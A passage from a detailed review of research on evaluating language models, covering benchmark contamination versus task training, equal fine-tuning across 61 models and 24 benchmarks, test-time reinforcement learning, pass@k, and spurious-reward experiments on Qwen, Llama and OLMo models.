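The second check changed the test and kept the models the same. ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both come with four possible answers, but testers usually score them by the cloze method, which leaves the list of options out of the prompt. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. In MMLU, the prompt lists the options under letters and the model picks one.

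For example, a question might ask which gas plants take in from the air. In a cloze test, the model gets the point if it assigns a higher probability to "carbon dioxide" as the continuation than to "oxygen" or either of the other two answers. In a multiple-choice test where carbon dioxide is option B, the model has to produce the letter B, so it must both identify the answer and match it to its letter. Small models are often poor at matching answers to letters and tend to favour A whatever the question.

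The researchers tested all 56 base models before and after giving them the same task training. The table shows how many points apart newer and older models scored at equal compute.

| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the multiple-choice differences before equal training are significant. When the researchers made the opposite change on MMLU, from multiple choice to cloze, a lead of about 7 points shrank to less than 1.

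These results are hard to explain by contamination. The questions and the correct answers are the same in both formats, so a model that had memorised them should do better in both. The newer models did better only when they had to choose a letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models beat older ones on MMLU mainly because they are better at multiple-choice questions, and that they don't necessarily have more knowledge.

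Contamination could produce the same pattern if the leaked material had lettered answers. A model could then have memorised that the answer to a certain question is C, which would not help it much in a cloze test. But this would have had to happen for ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, and it would not explain why training on other questions brought the older models level with the newer ones.

The format check doesn't work on GSM8K, where the model writes out its own answer. This limitation matters because GSM8K showed the larger lead, and the Hugging Face leaderboard team had singled it out as a benchmark that appeared in some instruction-tuning sets. The evidence against memorisation there is less direct. If memorised answers had produced most of the 19-point lead, training on other maths problems should have left much of it in place, unless that training also overwrote what the models had memorised.

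Two harder benchmarks help a little in ruling out contamination as the cause of the newer models' lead. The leaderboard's creators considered GPQA safe from contamination because access to its questions is restricted, and MuSR, a reasoning test, because it was so new. The newer models still led by 1.4 points on GPQA and 1.5 on MuSR, and both leads disappeared once all the models had the same task training. But these leads were small, and the best model on GPQA scored only about 10 points higher than the worst.

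More recent work makes the line between task practice and contamination less clear. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the post-training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for reworded benchmark questions, which ordinary filters miss. They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 and Qwen models on such rewordings. Scores rose even on questions from the same benchmark that had no reworded version in the training data, but did not rise on related benchmarks. Training on material that was only similar in topic did not have this effect.

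So training on disguised test questions can give a model an advantage that, within one benchmark, looks just like the advantage from legitimate task training. Some of what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues count as task training on GSM8K could be of this kind. This explanation is less likely for ARC and HellaSwag, since knowledge gained from a reworded question should also have shown up in the cloze test.

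### Families, rankings and progress

To show how this affects comparisons between families, the researchers picked three that had probably done very different amounts of task training. EleutherAI's Pythia models learned from the Pile, a curated text collection that contains little resembling a benchmark. Llama 2 learned mostly from web text, which probably contains somewhat more benchmark-like text. Alibaba included instruction data in the pretraining of Qwen 1.5.

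As released, Qwen 1.5 looked like the best family at every level of compute, and no Pythia model did better than chance, so making Pythia larger might have seemed a waste of money. After all the models received the same task training, the scores of all three families rose with compute along nearly the same line. Llama 2 70B still scored far higher than a small Pythia model, but by about as much as its extra compute would predict.

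The comparison between Pythia and Llama 2 depends on the shape of that line, because no Pythia model used a similar amount of compute to any Llama 2 model. The largest Pythia model used about 2 × 10²² FLOPs and the smallest Llama 2 model about 8 × 10²². Only Qwen 1.5 overlaps with both. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues judge the similarity from a plot and report no separate statistical test for the three families, so they could have missed a modest difference between the families.

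Giving every model the same training also changed the full ranking of 56. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models moved by an average of 7.7 places and as many as 21 on GSM8K, and by an average of 4.8 places and as many as 16 on MMLU. Some of this movement means little, because many older models scored close to chance before the training, and a tiny change in score can move a model several places when others have similar scores. But a shift of 21 places is large enough to change which model a developer would choose to build on.

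The apparent progress of the field shrank even more than the gaps between models. At each level of compute, the researchers compared the best score of any older model with the best score of any model, old or new. The area between the two resulting curves measures how much the newer models improved on the older ones. Giving every model the same task training cut this area sixfold on MMLU, from 0.18 to 0.03, and about fivefold on GSM8K, from 0.42 to 0.08.

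This comparison measures only progress per unit of pretraining compute. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B, which used similar pretraining compute, but it takes far less compute to run and fine-tune because it is much smaller. Developers of newer models often train small models on more text than is optimal for the compute they use. Such models should do slightly worse than models that split the same compute optimally between size and text, so if they keep up with older models, that may hide a small improvement in pretraining.

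Equal training also affects emergence, the tendency of some abilities to stay at chance level as models grow and then improve suddenly. For the older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² FLOPs, the compute used to train Pythia 6.9B. After the models were trained on 64,000 multiple-choice examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the compute used to train Pythia 410M, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale accounted for 95% of the variation in scores instead of 63%. GSM8K scores followed a similar pattern. On MMLU, the sudden rise remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a graded measure instead of the all-or-nothing marking to which some researchers had attributed emergence. At least on these two benchmarks, a small model that scores at chance may simply be unprepared for the task.

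### Whether task training caused the lead

The researchers claim that newer models did better because they had trained more on the test task. In an appendix, they assume that a model's date affects how much compute its developer used and how much task training it received. Compute may also affect task training, since a larger body of text is likely to contain more task material. All three can affect the score. Nobody can observe how much task training a model has had, but fine-tuning every model on the same data is supposed to equalize it, so that any remaining lead must come from something else. On this analysis, task training accounts for 7.1 points of the newer models' lead on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, and the researchers detect no contribution from anything else.

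Giving every model the same task training makes them equally prepared only if practice stops helping after a certain amount. Suppose an older model has seen 1,000 maths problems and a newer one a million. If both then train on 600,000 more, they will have seen 601,000 and 1.6 million. The newer model is still better prepared unless its extra million or so problems bring no further benefit. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that the older models caught up, which suggests that the training was sufficient. But the scores would look the same if the newer models had kept some advantage from practice and were slightly worse in other ways.

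Fine-tuning also has to have much the same effect as task material mixed into pretraining. The classifier experiment is the main evidence for that.

The training settings could have favoured the older models. The learning rate, which controls how much each batch of data changes the model, mattered far more than any other setting. Several newer models (the Qwen 2 models, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and two Olmo models) got worse at the standard rate, so the researchers gave them a lower one. As a check, they tried five learning rates on the MMLU data and gave each newer model its best one, while the older models kept their original settings. The estimated difference moved by only 1 point, from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones. They report no such check for GSM8K.

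The choice of data is a greater difficulty. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement learning version of the method, notes that MMLU's training set is mostly about reading comprehension, while the test is about general knowledge. This mismatch is almost an advantage for the MMLU result, because reading exercises can hardly have taught the older models law or chemistry, so they probably learned how to handle the format. On reasoning tasks, however, fine-tuning the same base model on different datasets can lead to very different scores, so the ranking may depend on which dataset the evaluator picks.

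Unsuitable data may also explain why the method worked less well on two other benchmarks. Equal training reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in MATH. Both remaining leads were significant. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the training questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro's questions to four options, the lead after training was 1.6 points and no longer significant. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't rule out that newer models really are a little better at hard questions.

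Even if all the assumptions hold, "task training" includes any effect of a model's pretraining that a few hundred thousand examples can reproduce. On MMLU, this seems to be mostly the ability to answer in the right format, which few people would call knowledge. On GSM8K, the examples were 600,000 maths problems, and older models may well have learned some maths from them. If so, the newer models really were better at maths as released, and equal training shows only that other developers could have closed the gap with little extra training.

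The method also needs public task data as good as the data developers use privately. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that an advantage from proprietary task data could be hard to correct for. If one company has paid experts to write a large set of legal problems, an evaluator who fine-tunes every model on a smaller public set will leave part of that company's advantage in place and may mistake it for capability. The same problem arises in specialised fields where little task data exists.

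All 56 models date from June 2024 or earlier, and the largest of the newer ones is small by current standards. Zhang and colleagues have since applied the method to 61 models and many more benchmarks, but the figures of 7 and 19 points come from a period when only some developers had started putting task data into pretraining. If nearly all developers now do so, their base models may differ less in task practice on familiar formats such as multiple choice, and more on tasks for which only a few companies have good training data.

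## Equal fine-tuning across 24 benchmarks, and its limits

The study of 56 base models relied mainly on two benchmarks. A developer choosing a base model also needs to know whether the ranking after equal training on one task holds for other tasks. Models as released often rank differently on different benchmarks, even when the benchmarks are meant to test the same skill. Zhang and colleagues tested whether equal fine-tuning makes the rankings agree.

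### Models, tasks and training

The study used 61 models from six families: 26 from Qwen, eight each from Llama, Gemma and Pythia, seven from Yi and four from GPT-2. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and all came out before 2025. Twenty-four of them are instruction-tuned versions of base models also in the set. The 24 benchmarks cover language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, maths and medicine.

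The researchers fine-tuned each of 61 models separately on each of 24 benchmarks, using up to 50,000 of the benchmark's own training questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They used LoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original parameters fixed and training a small number of added ones. They trained each model for five passes through the data at each of three learning rates, then tested the saved version that did best on a separate set of validation questions. For instruction-tuned models, they also tried the training data with and without the chat format.

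All models trained on the same data, each with the settings that suited it best. This reduces a risk in the earlier study, where one standard learning rate had harmed several newer models. If training did not improve a model, the researchers kept its original score. This happened rarely, mostly with models under 500 million parameters.

### How far the benchmarks agree

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

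τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, D, C, they order two of the six pairs differently (A and B, C and D) and the other four the same way, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

The average τ over all 276 pairs of benchmarks was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after equal training. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank 76% of the 1,830 pairs formed by the 61 models in the same order, and a τ of 0.76 means 88%. Equal training halved the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in opposite orders, from 24% to 12%.

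Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. The largest change was for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that models answer in their own words. Its average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Both exceptions involve Social-IQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. Its agreement with MathQA fell from 0.74 to 0.67, and its agreement with CommonsenseQA fell from 0.72 to 0.59, although Social-IQA and CommonsenseQA are both supposed to test common sense.

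Putting five solved examples in the prompt raised the average τ only to 0.61, so light preparation brought a little over a third of the improvement. Agreement still rose from 0.58 to 0.77 when the researchers counted statistically insignificant differences as ties, so tiny score differences don't explain the result. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* partly replicates the finding. Its reinforcement learning version of the method, which needs no separate training data, also brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA closer together.

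Kendall's τ does not measure the size of the gap between two models. If equal training shrinks model B's lead over model A from 20 points to 4, B still ranks above A and τ stays the same. The study therefore shows that rankings become more consistent, but not how much of the gap between two families comes from preparation.

### Agreement among models of the same size

The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a factor of 200, and almost any sensible test will rank the largest above the smallest. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues calculated the average τ separately for models of similar size.

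| Parameters (billions) | As released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Equal training helped in every group, but agreement among the larger models stayed low. A τ of 0.28 means that two benchmarks rank about 64% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Zhang and colleagues expected the drop, because a model's potential depends strongly on its pretraining compute, and models of one size differ less in compute. But a developer's budget often fixes the model's size, leaving a choice between families. For that choice, one benchmark after equal training is a much weaker guide than one would expect from the headline figure.

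Some of this disagreement may be noise, since models of the same size have similar scores and small errors can change their ranking. The groups are also small. Judging by the models' names, the 9-to-10-billion-parameter group contains only two Gemma and three Yi models.

The results within families also suggest that differences in compute explain the rise in agreement. The Pythia models were all trained on 300 billion tokens and differ mainly in size, and therefore in compute. Agreement among them rose from 0.25 to 0.88. The Yi models had similar amounts of pretraining compute, and their agreement rose only from 0.25 to 0.30.

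### Predicting the ranking before any task training

If fine-tuning alone had produced the consistent ranking, nothing measured beforehand should predict it well. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict it from perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. They reported the result in bits per byte, a related measure that is comparable across models that split text into tokens differently.

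The test texts were Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and scientific abstracts, all from 2025, so none of the models could have been trained on them. The comparison excludes the Gemma models because the test software handled long texts incorrectly for them. In its measurements, Gemma 7B predicted Wikipedia text much worse than a Pythia model with 410 million parameters.

For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning with an average τ of 0.78, about as well as the benchmarks agreed with each other. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51. The lower figure makes sense because instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

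The result for base models again covers a wide range of sizes, and larger models usually have both lower perplexity and higher scores. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) removed the effect of size by comparing 50 variants of a model with 1 billion parameters. They made the variants by continuing the model's pretraining with different data and training objectives, then fine-tuned them all on the same tasks. The variant with lower perplexity did better after fine-tuning in only 33% to 38% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

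This was a hard test for perplexity. Some of the variants were trained to fill in missing passages instead of predicting the next token, which probably raised their ordinary perplexity without making them worse at learning tasks. A version of perplexity based on missing passages identified the better variant 61% to 70% of the time. The families in the 61-model study have more similar training objectives, so ordinary perplexity may work better for them. But the τ of 0.78 doesn't show that perplexity can identify the better of two base models of the same size.

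### A nearly rank-one table of scores

The study's scores form a table with one row for each benchmark and one column for each model. The table is rank one if a single number per model is enough to reproduce all of that model's scores, once we know how difficult each benchmark is and how strongly it responds to that number. In this invented example, the models' numbers are −1, 0 and 1:

| | Model A (−1) | Model B (0) | Model C (1) |
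|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1: 60 + 10 × number | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Benchmark 2: 40 + 5 × number | 35 | 40 | 45 |

If C scored 70 on the first benchmark but only 35 on the second, we would need two numbers to describe each model instead of one. The second number might represent a skill that only one benchmark requires.

One number per model doesn't explain all the variation in real benchmark scores, so Zhang and colleagues used principal component analysis to measure how much it does explain. This method finds the number for each model that explains the most variation in scores, then a second that explains the most of what remains, and so on. For the models as released, the first component explained 70% of the variance and the second 13%. After equal training, the first explained 86% and the second 7%. Among the Qwen models alone, the first component's share rose from 74% to 93%.

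Even without equal training, a few factors usually capture most of the variation in a table of benchmark scores. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) explains that scores on related subjects rise and fall together. Models that are strong in college-level chemistry, for example, are usually strong in high-school chemistry too. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that two factors explain more than 90% of the variance in a table of publicly reported scores. Equal training mainly weakens the factors after the first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these later factors reflect how much each model had practised particular tasks. They might also reflect real specialisation, since a model that was good at maths when released could lose its lead once all the others had trained on maths too.

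The first component rises with pretraining compute, which explains some of the overlap between families. Pythia 12B and Qwen 1.5 1.8B used similar amounts of compute, about 2.2 and 2.6 × 10²² FLOPs, and ranked only two places apart even though the Pythia model has over six times as many parameters. Compute doesn't explain everything, since Gemma 7B ranked just above Llama 3 8B with less than half the compute. The researchers report no significance test for such differences. They suggest that architecture and pretraining data may explain some of the variance beyond the first component.

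The same ranking includes 24 pairs of a base model and the developer's instruction-tuned version. The two ranked next to each other in 13 pairs, and the base model ranked higher in 17. The largest difference was for Gemma 7B, whose instruction-tuned version ranked 16 places below the base model. Equal task training seems to have removed most of the advantage that instruction tuning gives on these benchmarks, and instruction tuning may have made some models slightly harder to adapt.

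### Whether equal training teaches or reveals

One objection is that fine-tuning teaches the task and erases differences that users care about. Suppose one developer pretrains its model on a lot of medical text and another uses none. If both models are then fine-tuned on 50,000 medical exam questions, the second model may nearly catch up. The ranking after fine-tuning would no longer reflect a difference that matters to a hospital using the models as released.

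Zhang and colleagues answer partly by pointing out that perplexity, measured before any task training, predicts the later ranking. They argue that the ranking therefore reflects the models' inherent potential and is not an artefact of fine-tuning. This is good evidence that fine-tuning did not create the broad order of the models, but it doesn't show that their special strengths survived. Fine-tuning could erase an advantage in medicine while preserving a general advantage from more pretraining, and perplexity on Wikipedia would predict the result just as well.

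They also recommend the method only to people who will adapt a model, and keep direct evaluation for judging whether a model is ready to use. This answers the objection about the hospital, which should look at the scores of the models as released. But a difference that disappears after equal fine-tuning may still have been a difference in capability, because the models may have learned something new from the training questions.

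The best model to adapt may also depend on how much training data someone has. *No Second Run* (2026) proposes fine-tuning models on increasing amounts of the same data and measuring how many points each gains per tenfold increase. Suppose model A scores 50 after 1,000 examples and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while model B scores 48 and gains 10. A leads by 2 points at 1,000 examples, but B leads by 3 at 10,000. A needs 100,000 examples to reach 60, while B needs about 16,000. Zhang and colleagues used one amount of data per benchmark, so their rankings can't show where one model would overtake another.

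### Tasks the rankings may not cover

The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice. Of 37 candidates with at least 1,000 training examples, nine required the model to write its own answer. The researchers kept only two of these, NQ-Open and GSM8K. They dropped the other seven because those took a lot of compute to run and were too hard for small models such as GPT-2.

They also dropped five multiple-choice benchmarks because more than a fifth of the models, most of them very small, did not improve after training. Dropping these makes the method look somewhat more reliable than it is, because equal training failed to prepare many models for them. They dropped a sixth, Paws-EN, because its ranking of the released models ran opposite to the rankings on almost all the other benchmarks. They attribute this to an odd prompt. Leaving out Paws-EN raised the average agreement before training, so the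 omission probably did not exaggerate the improvement.

Potential on multiple-choice tests may be a poor predictor of potential on open-ended work. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a weak correlation between base models' scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU and their instruction-tuned versions' scores on HealthBench, which grades free-form medical advice. They got much better predictions by checking whether the base model assigned a higher probability to a good answer than to a slightly flawed one. This method reached a correlation of 0.91 on a test of complex instructions.

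Their evidence doesn't directly contradict Zhang and colleagues, who compared scores after the same training. Li and colleagues tested models with up to a trillion parameters, so the instruction-tuned versions were presumably the developers' own releases. If so, part of the weak correlation may come from differences in how well each developer tuned its model.

None of the 24 benchmarks tests hours of work with tools, such as an agent repairing a large program. Equal training for such work would need many examples of long tasks and a way to check the results. Zhang and colleagues point out that many newer benchmarks come with no training data. They also tested no model above 14 billion parameters, because they had limited computing power. It is an open question whether one factor would dominate as strongly among much larger models doing agent tasks.

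### Why closed models are hard to include

An evaluator can fine-tune a closed model only through its provider's service, and OpenAI is closing its service. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from using the service, and in July it also barred those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job.

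OpenAI's fine-tuning service had already fallen behind the company's best models. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer discussion thread, one user complained that supervised fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini. OpenAI's *Deprecations* schedules the shutdown of o4-mini for 23 October 2026 and of GPT-4.1 for 14 January 2027, when fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will also stop working. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have little more than a week to test the result.

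A fine-tuning service that covered current models would still not make the comparison fully equal, because the evaluator would start from a model the provider had already post-trained and could use only the training methods and settings on offer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some providers don't easily allow fine-tuning. They argue that this is the providers' fault and that wider use of their method would give companies a reason to make models easier to train. Until that happens, an evaluator comparing an open-weight model with a closed one can give the extra training only to the open-weight model, which could make the closed model's lead look smaller than it would be after equal training.

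## Reasoning models: equal reinforcement learning and unequal responses

Many reasoning benchmarks have no training questions. AIME, an American school maths competition, has 30 test questions a year and no official practice set, so an evaluator who wants to fine-tune every model equally has to find problems elsewhere. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Kun Wang and Reinhard Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model from Alibaba, on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections in turn. Its score on MATH-500, 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

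Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a rule for scoring answers, not worked solutions. But the same training can greatly improve one model family and barely improve another.

### Reinforcement learning on the test questions

Wang and Heckel's method trains a model on one problem with a known answer. The model attempts the problem 32 times, a program rewards the attempts that end in the correct answer, and the process repeats 100 times. Training on one problem can teach a model to put its final answer where the grading program checks for it, but it can't teach much mathematics.

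The model then trains on the benchmark's own questions, without their answers. It writes 32 attempts at each question, and the program treats the most common final answer as correct. If 14 attempts end in 73, 6 end in 70 and the rest end in various other numbers, the 14 earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, even if the right answer is 70.

Both stages use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares attempts at the same problem with one another:

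advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the example, the average reward is 14/32, so the 14 attempts have an advantage of about +1.1 and the other 18 about −0.9. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

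Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to reasoning models that Alibaba and other teams had built from it. In published scores, the tuned models led the base model by an average of 27.07 points. After all of them received the same reinforcement learning, the gap almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the tuned ones. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on solutions generated by DeepSeek's much larger R1 and kept its advantage.

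Part of the 27 points may come from differences in testing. Wang and Heckel took the scores before training from other teams' papers but measured the scores after training themselves, with one prompt and a limit of 3,072 tokens per answer. Their one Llama pair suggests how much these conditions can matter. The base model, a version of Llama 3.2 3B that had apparently already trained on maths questions, had a published score of 0.6% on MATH-500, against 50.0% for the tuned version. After equal training, the two models scored 40.5% and 46.3%. Because the base model gained about 40 points with the help of one labelled problem, it had probably been failing to give answers that the grader could read. The tuned version lost almost 4 points despite its extra training, which suggests that the two sets of scores are not fully comparable. The token limit may also have held back DeepSeek-R1-Distill,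 which learned from long solutions, so its true lead could be larger.

### What the majority vote rewards

Wang and Heckel trained models on the test questions without the answers, so the models might have learned only those particular questions. To check for this, they split MATH-500 in half, trained models on 250 questions and tested them on both halves. The scores were nearly the same on each half, so the models were not just adapting to individual questions. The check can't rule out answers memorised during pretraining, because a model that had seen MATH-500 would probably have seen both halves, and voting could bring out the memorised answers in each.

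The method may also do little more than move the model's single-answer accuracy towards the accuracy it already had by majority vote, which requires no improvement in reasoning. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, and its wrong answers are spread over many different numbers. The most common answer is then almost always right, so rewarding it pushes the model's average score on that problem from 0.4 towards 1. On a problem where the most common answer is wrong, training pushes the score towards 0.

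Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the gains reported for reasoning training come from familiarity with the task, but that description may be too narrow. A model that gets a problem right in four attempts out of ten can already handle the format but lacks consistency. Consistency is useful to anyone who asks a question only once, but a competing developer can apparently add it with little training and almost no labelled data.

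Training on majority votes can fail badly when the model starts out weak. On a medical benchmark with four possible diagnoses, Wang and Heckel trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the majority vote alone, without the labelled example. The model ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers and scored 25%. Wang and Heckel also consider the method unsuitable for writing code, where agreement between attempts is a poor guide to whether a program works.

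The larger difficulty is that almost all the reasoning models in the comparison come from Qwen2.5-Math. Shao, Li and colleagues had already tried the two kinds of training separately on ten models in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). On Qwen models, learning from a single labelled problem and from majority votes on the test questions each worked about as well as training with correct answers. With few exceptions, neither improved Llama or OLMo models. The Llama pair suggests that combining them may work better, but one pair is weak evidence that the method prepares different families equally.

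### Counting solutions with pass@k

To find out whether training adds solutions or only makes existing ones more frequent, researchers give the model many attempts. A problem's pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Running exactly *k* attempts gives a noisy estimate, so testers generate a larger number *n*, count the correct ones *c*, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

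where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of *k* attempts that contain no correct one. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of these include only wrong ones. So pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53, while pass@1 is 0.2. A model's score on a benchmark is the average over all the problems.

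Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Given 256 attempts at each, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, but the trained model would solve only the first. Training therefore raises average pass@1 from 16% to 45% but lowers pass@256 from over 99% to 50%.

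### Whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B in one experiment on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
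|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model did nearly three times as well as the base model with one attempt but worse with 256, and longer training widened that deficit. The researchers saw base models overtake trained ones in a similar way, as attempts increased, in published models built on Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters, and in coding and visual problems. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms gave much the same result.

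Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models could solve. Given many attempts at the 30 AIME questions of 2024, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a group of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as practised at the time, makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but does not give it new ones.

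A model given hundreds of attempts at a maths problem may reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems. The AIME check covered only a handful of questions, and the reasoning was valid in five of the six clear cases. Lucky guesses are less likely to succeed in coding, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

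If Yue and colleagues are right, much of the gap between a reasoning model and a base model is in how reliably they produce correct answers. That gap matters less to someone with an automatic checker, who can run the base model 256 times and keep the solution that passes. Without a checker, they would have to pick out the correct solution from hundreds of wrong ones themselves.

Later work supports the finding for ordinary reinforcement learning but suggests that the limit can move. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) note that a model learns nothing through GRPO from problems it fails in every attempt, which are the ones most likely to require a new method. They therefore used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what each model could do, then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems,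 ten just within that limit and ten just beyond it. Next, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems suited to its level. They ran the whole cycle three times.

Across five starting models from Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, this raised average pass@256 on three maths benchmarks by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's few solutions could have supplied the new methods, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find those methods on its own.

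Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve. The Qwen model that Cheng and colleagues trained on maths, without a teacher, also solved more BoxNet planning tasks when it had 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually overtake the base model. Their longest run in the table was 450 steps on a model with 7 billion parameters. That is weak evidence about what a frontier developer can achieve with far more compute and with tasks that involve tools and feedback. Their result is best read as a description of short runs on maths and code, where most of the improvement seems to come from reliability.

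### The same rewards on Qwen, Llama and OLMo

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does, its effect should depend on the habits the model learned in pretraining. Shao and colleagues ran an extreme test of this by giving models rewards that had little or nothing to do with correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps on the same maths problems under each of five reward rules. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

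| Rule for giving a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 29.1 points |
| The answer matches the original model's majority vote | 27.1 points |
| The answer matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| The answer is in a box, whatever it is | 13.8 points |

In one model family, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with random rewards, rewards for matching wrong labels, and rewards for putting the answer in a box. The OLMo models improved significantly only with rewards for correct answers.

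Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to a behavior they call code reasoning. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to over 95%. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the model's improvement came from questions on which it switched from plain language to code.

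The researchers could produce some of the same effect without training, by making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Usual prompt | Answer starts with the Python sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

One sentence raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score about half as much as training on correct answers did, but it cut Llama's score by more than half. Models in the same family can also respond in opposite ways. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92% of its solutions but scored worse with code than without it, and nearly all of its improvement under training came from no longer writing code.

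It is less clear why random rewards should strengthen a useful habit, since they favour no answer on average. Shao and colleagues propose that the cause is GRPO's cap on how much one update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a cap of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% could rise to 100% without reaching the cap. The researchers argue that this imbalance favours whatever the model was already likely to write. When they removed the cap, random rewards no longer worked reliably, and performance in individual runs rose or fell by chance.

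*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes one rival view, which is that the effect of the cap is too small to matter and that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. A stronger model writes fewer wrong answers, so fewer of them earn a reward by accident. The review treats the question as open, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, models and settings for the cap.

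### Memorised answers as a rival explanation

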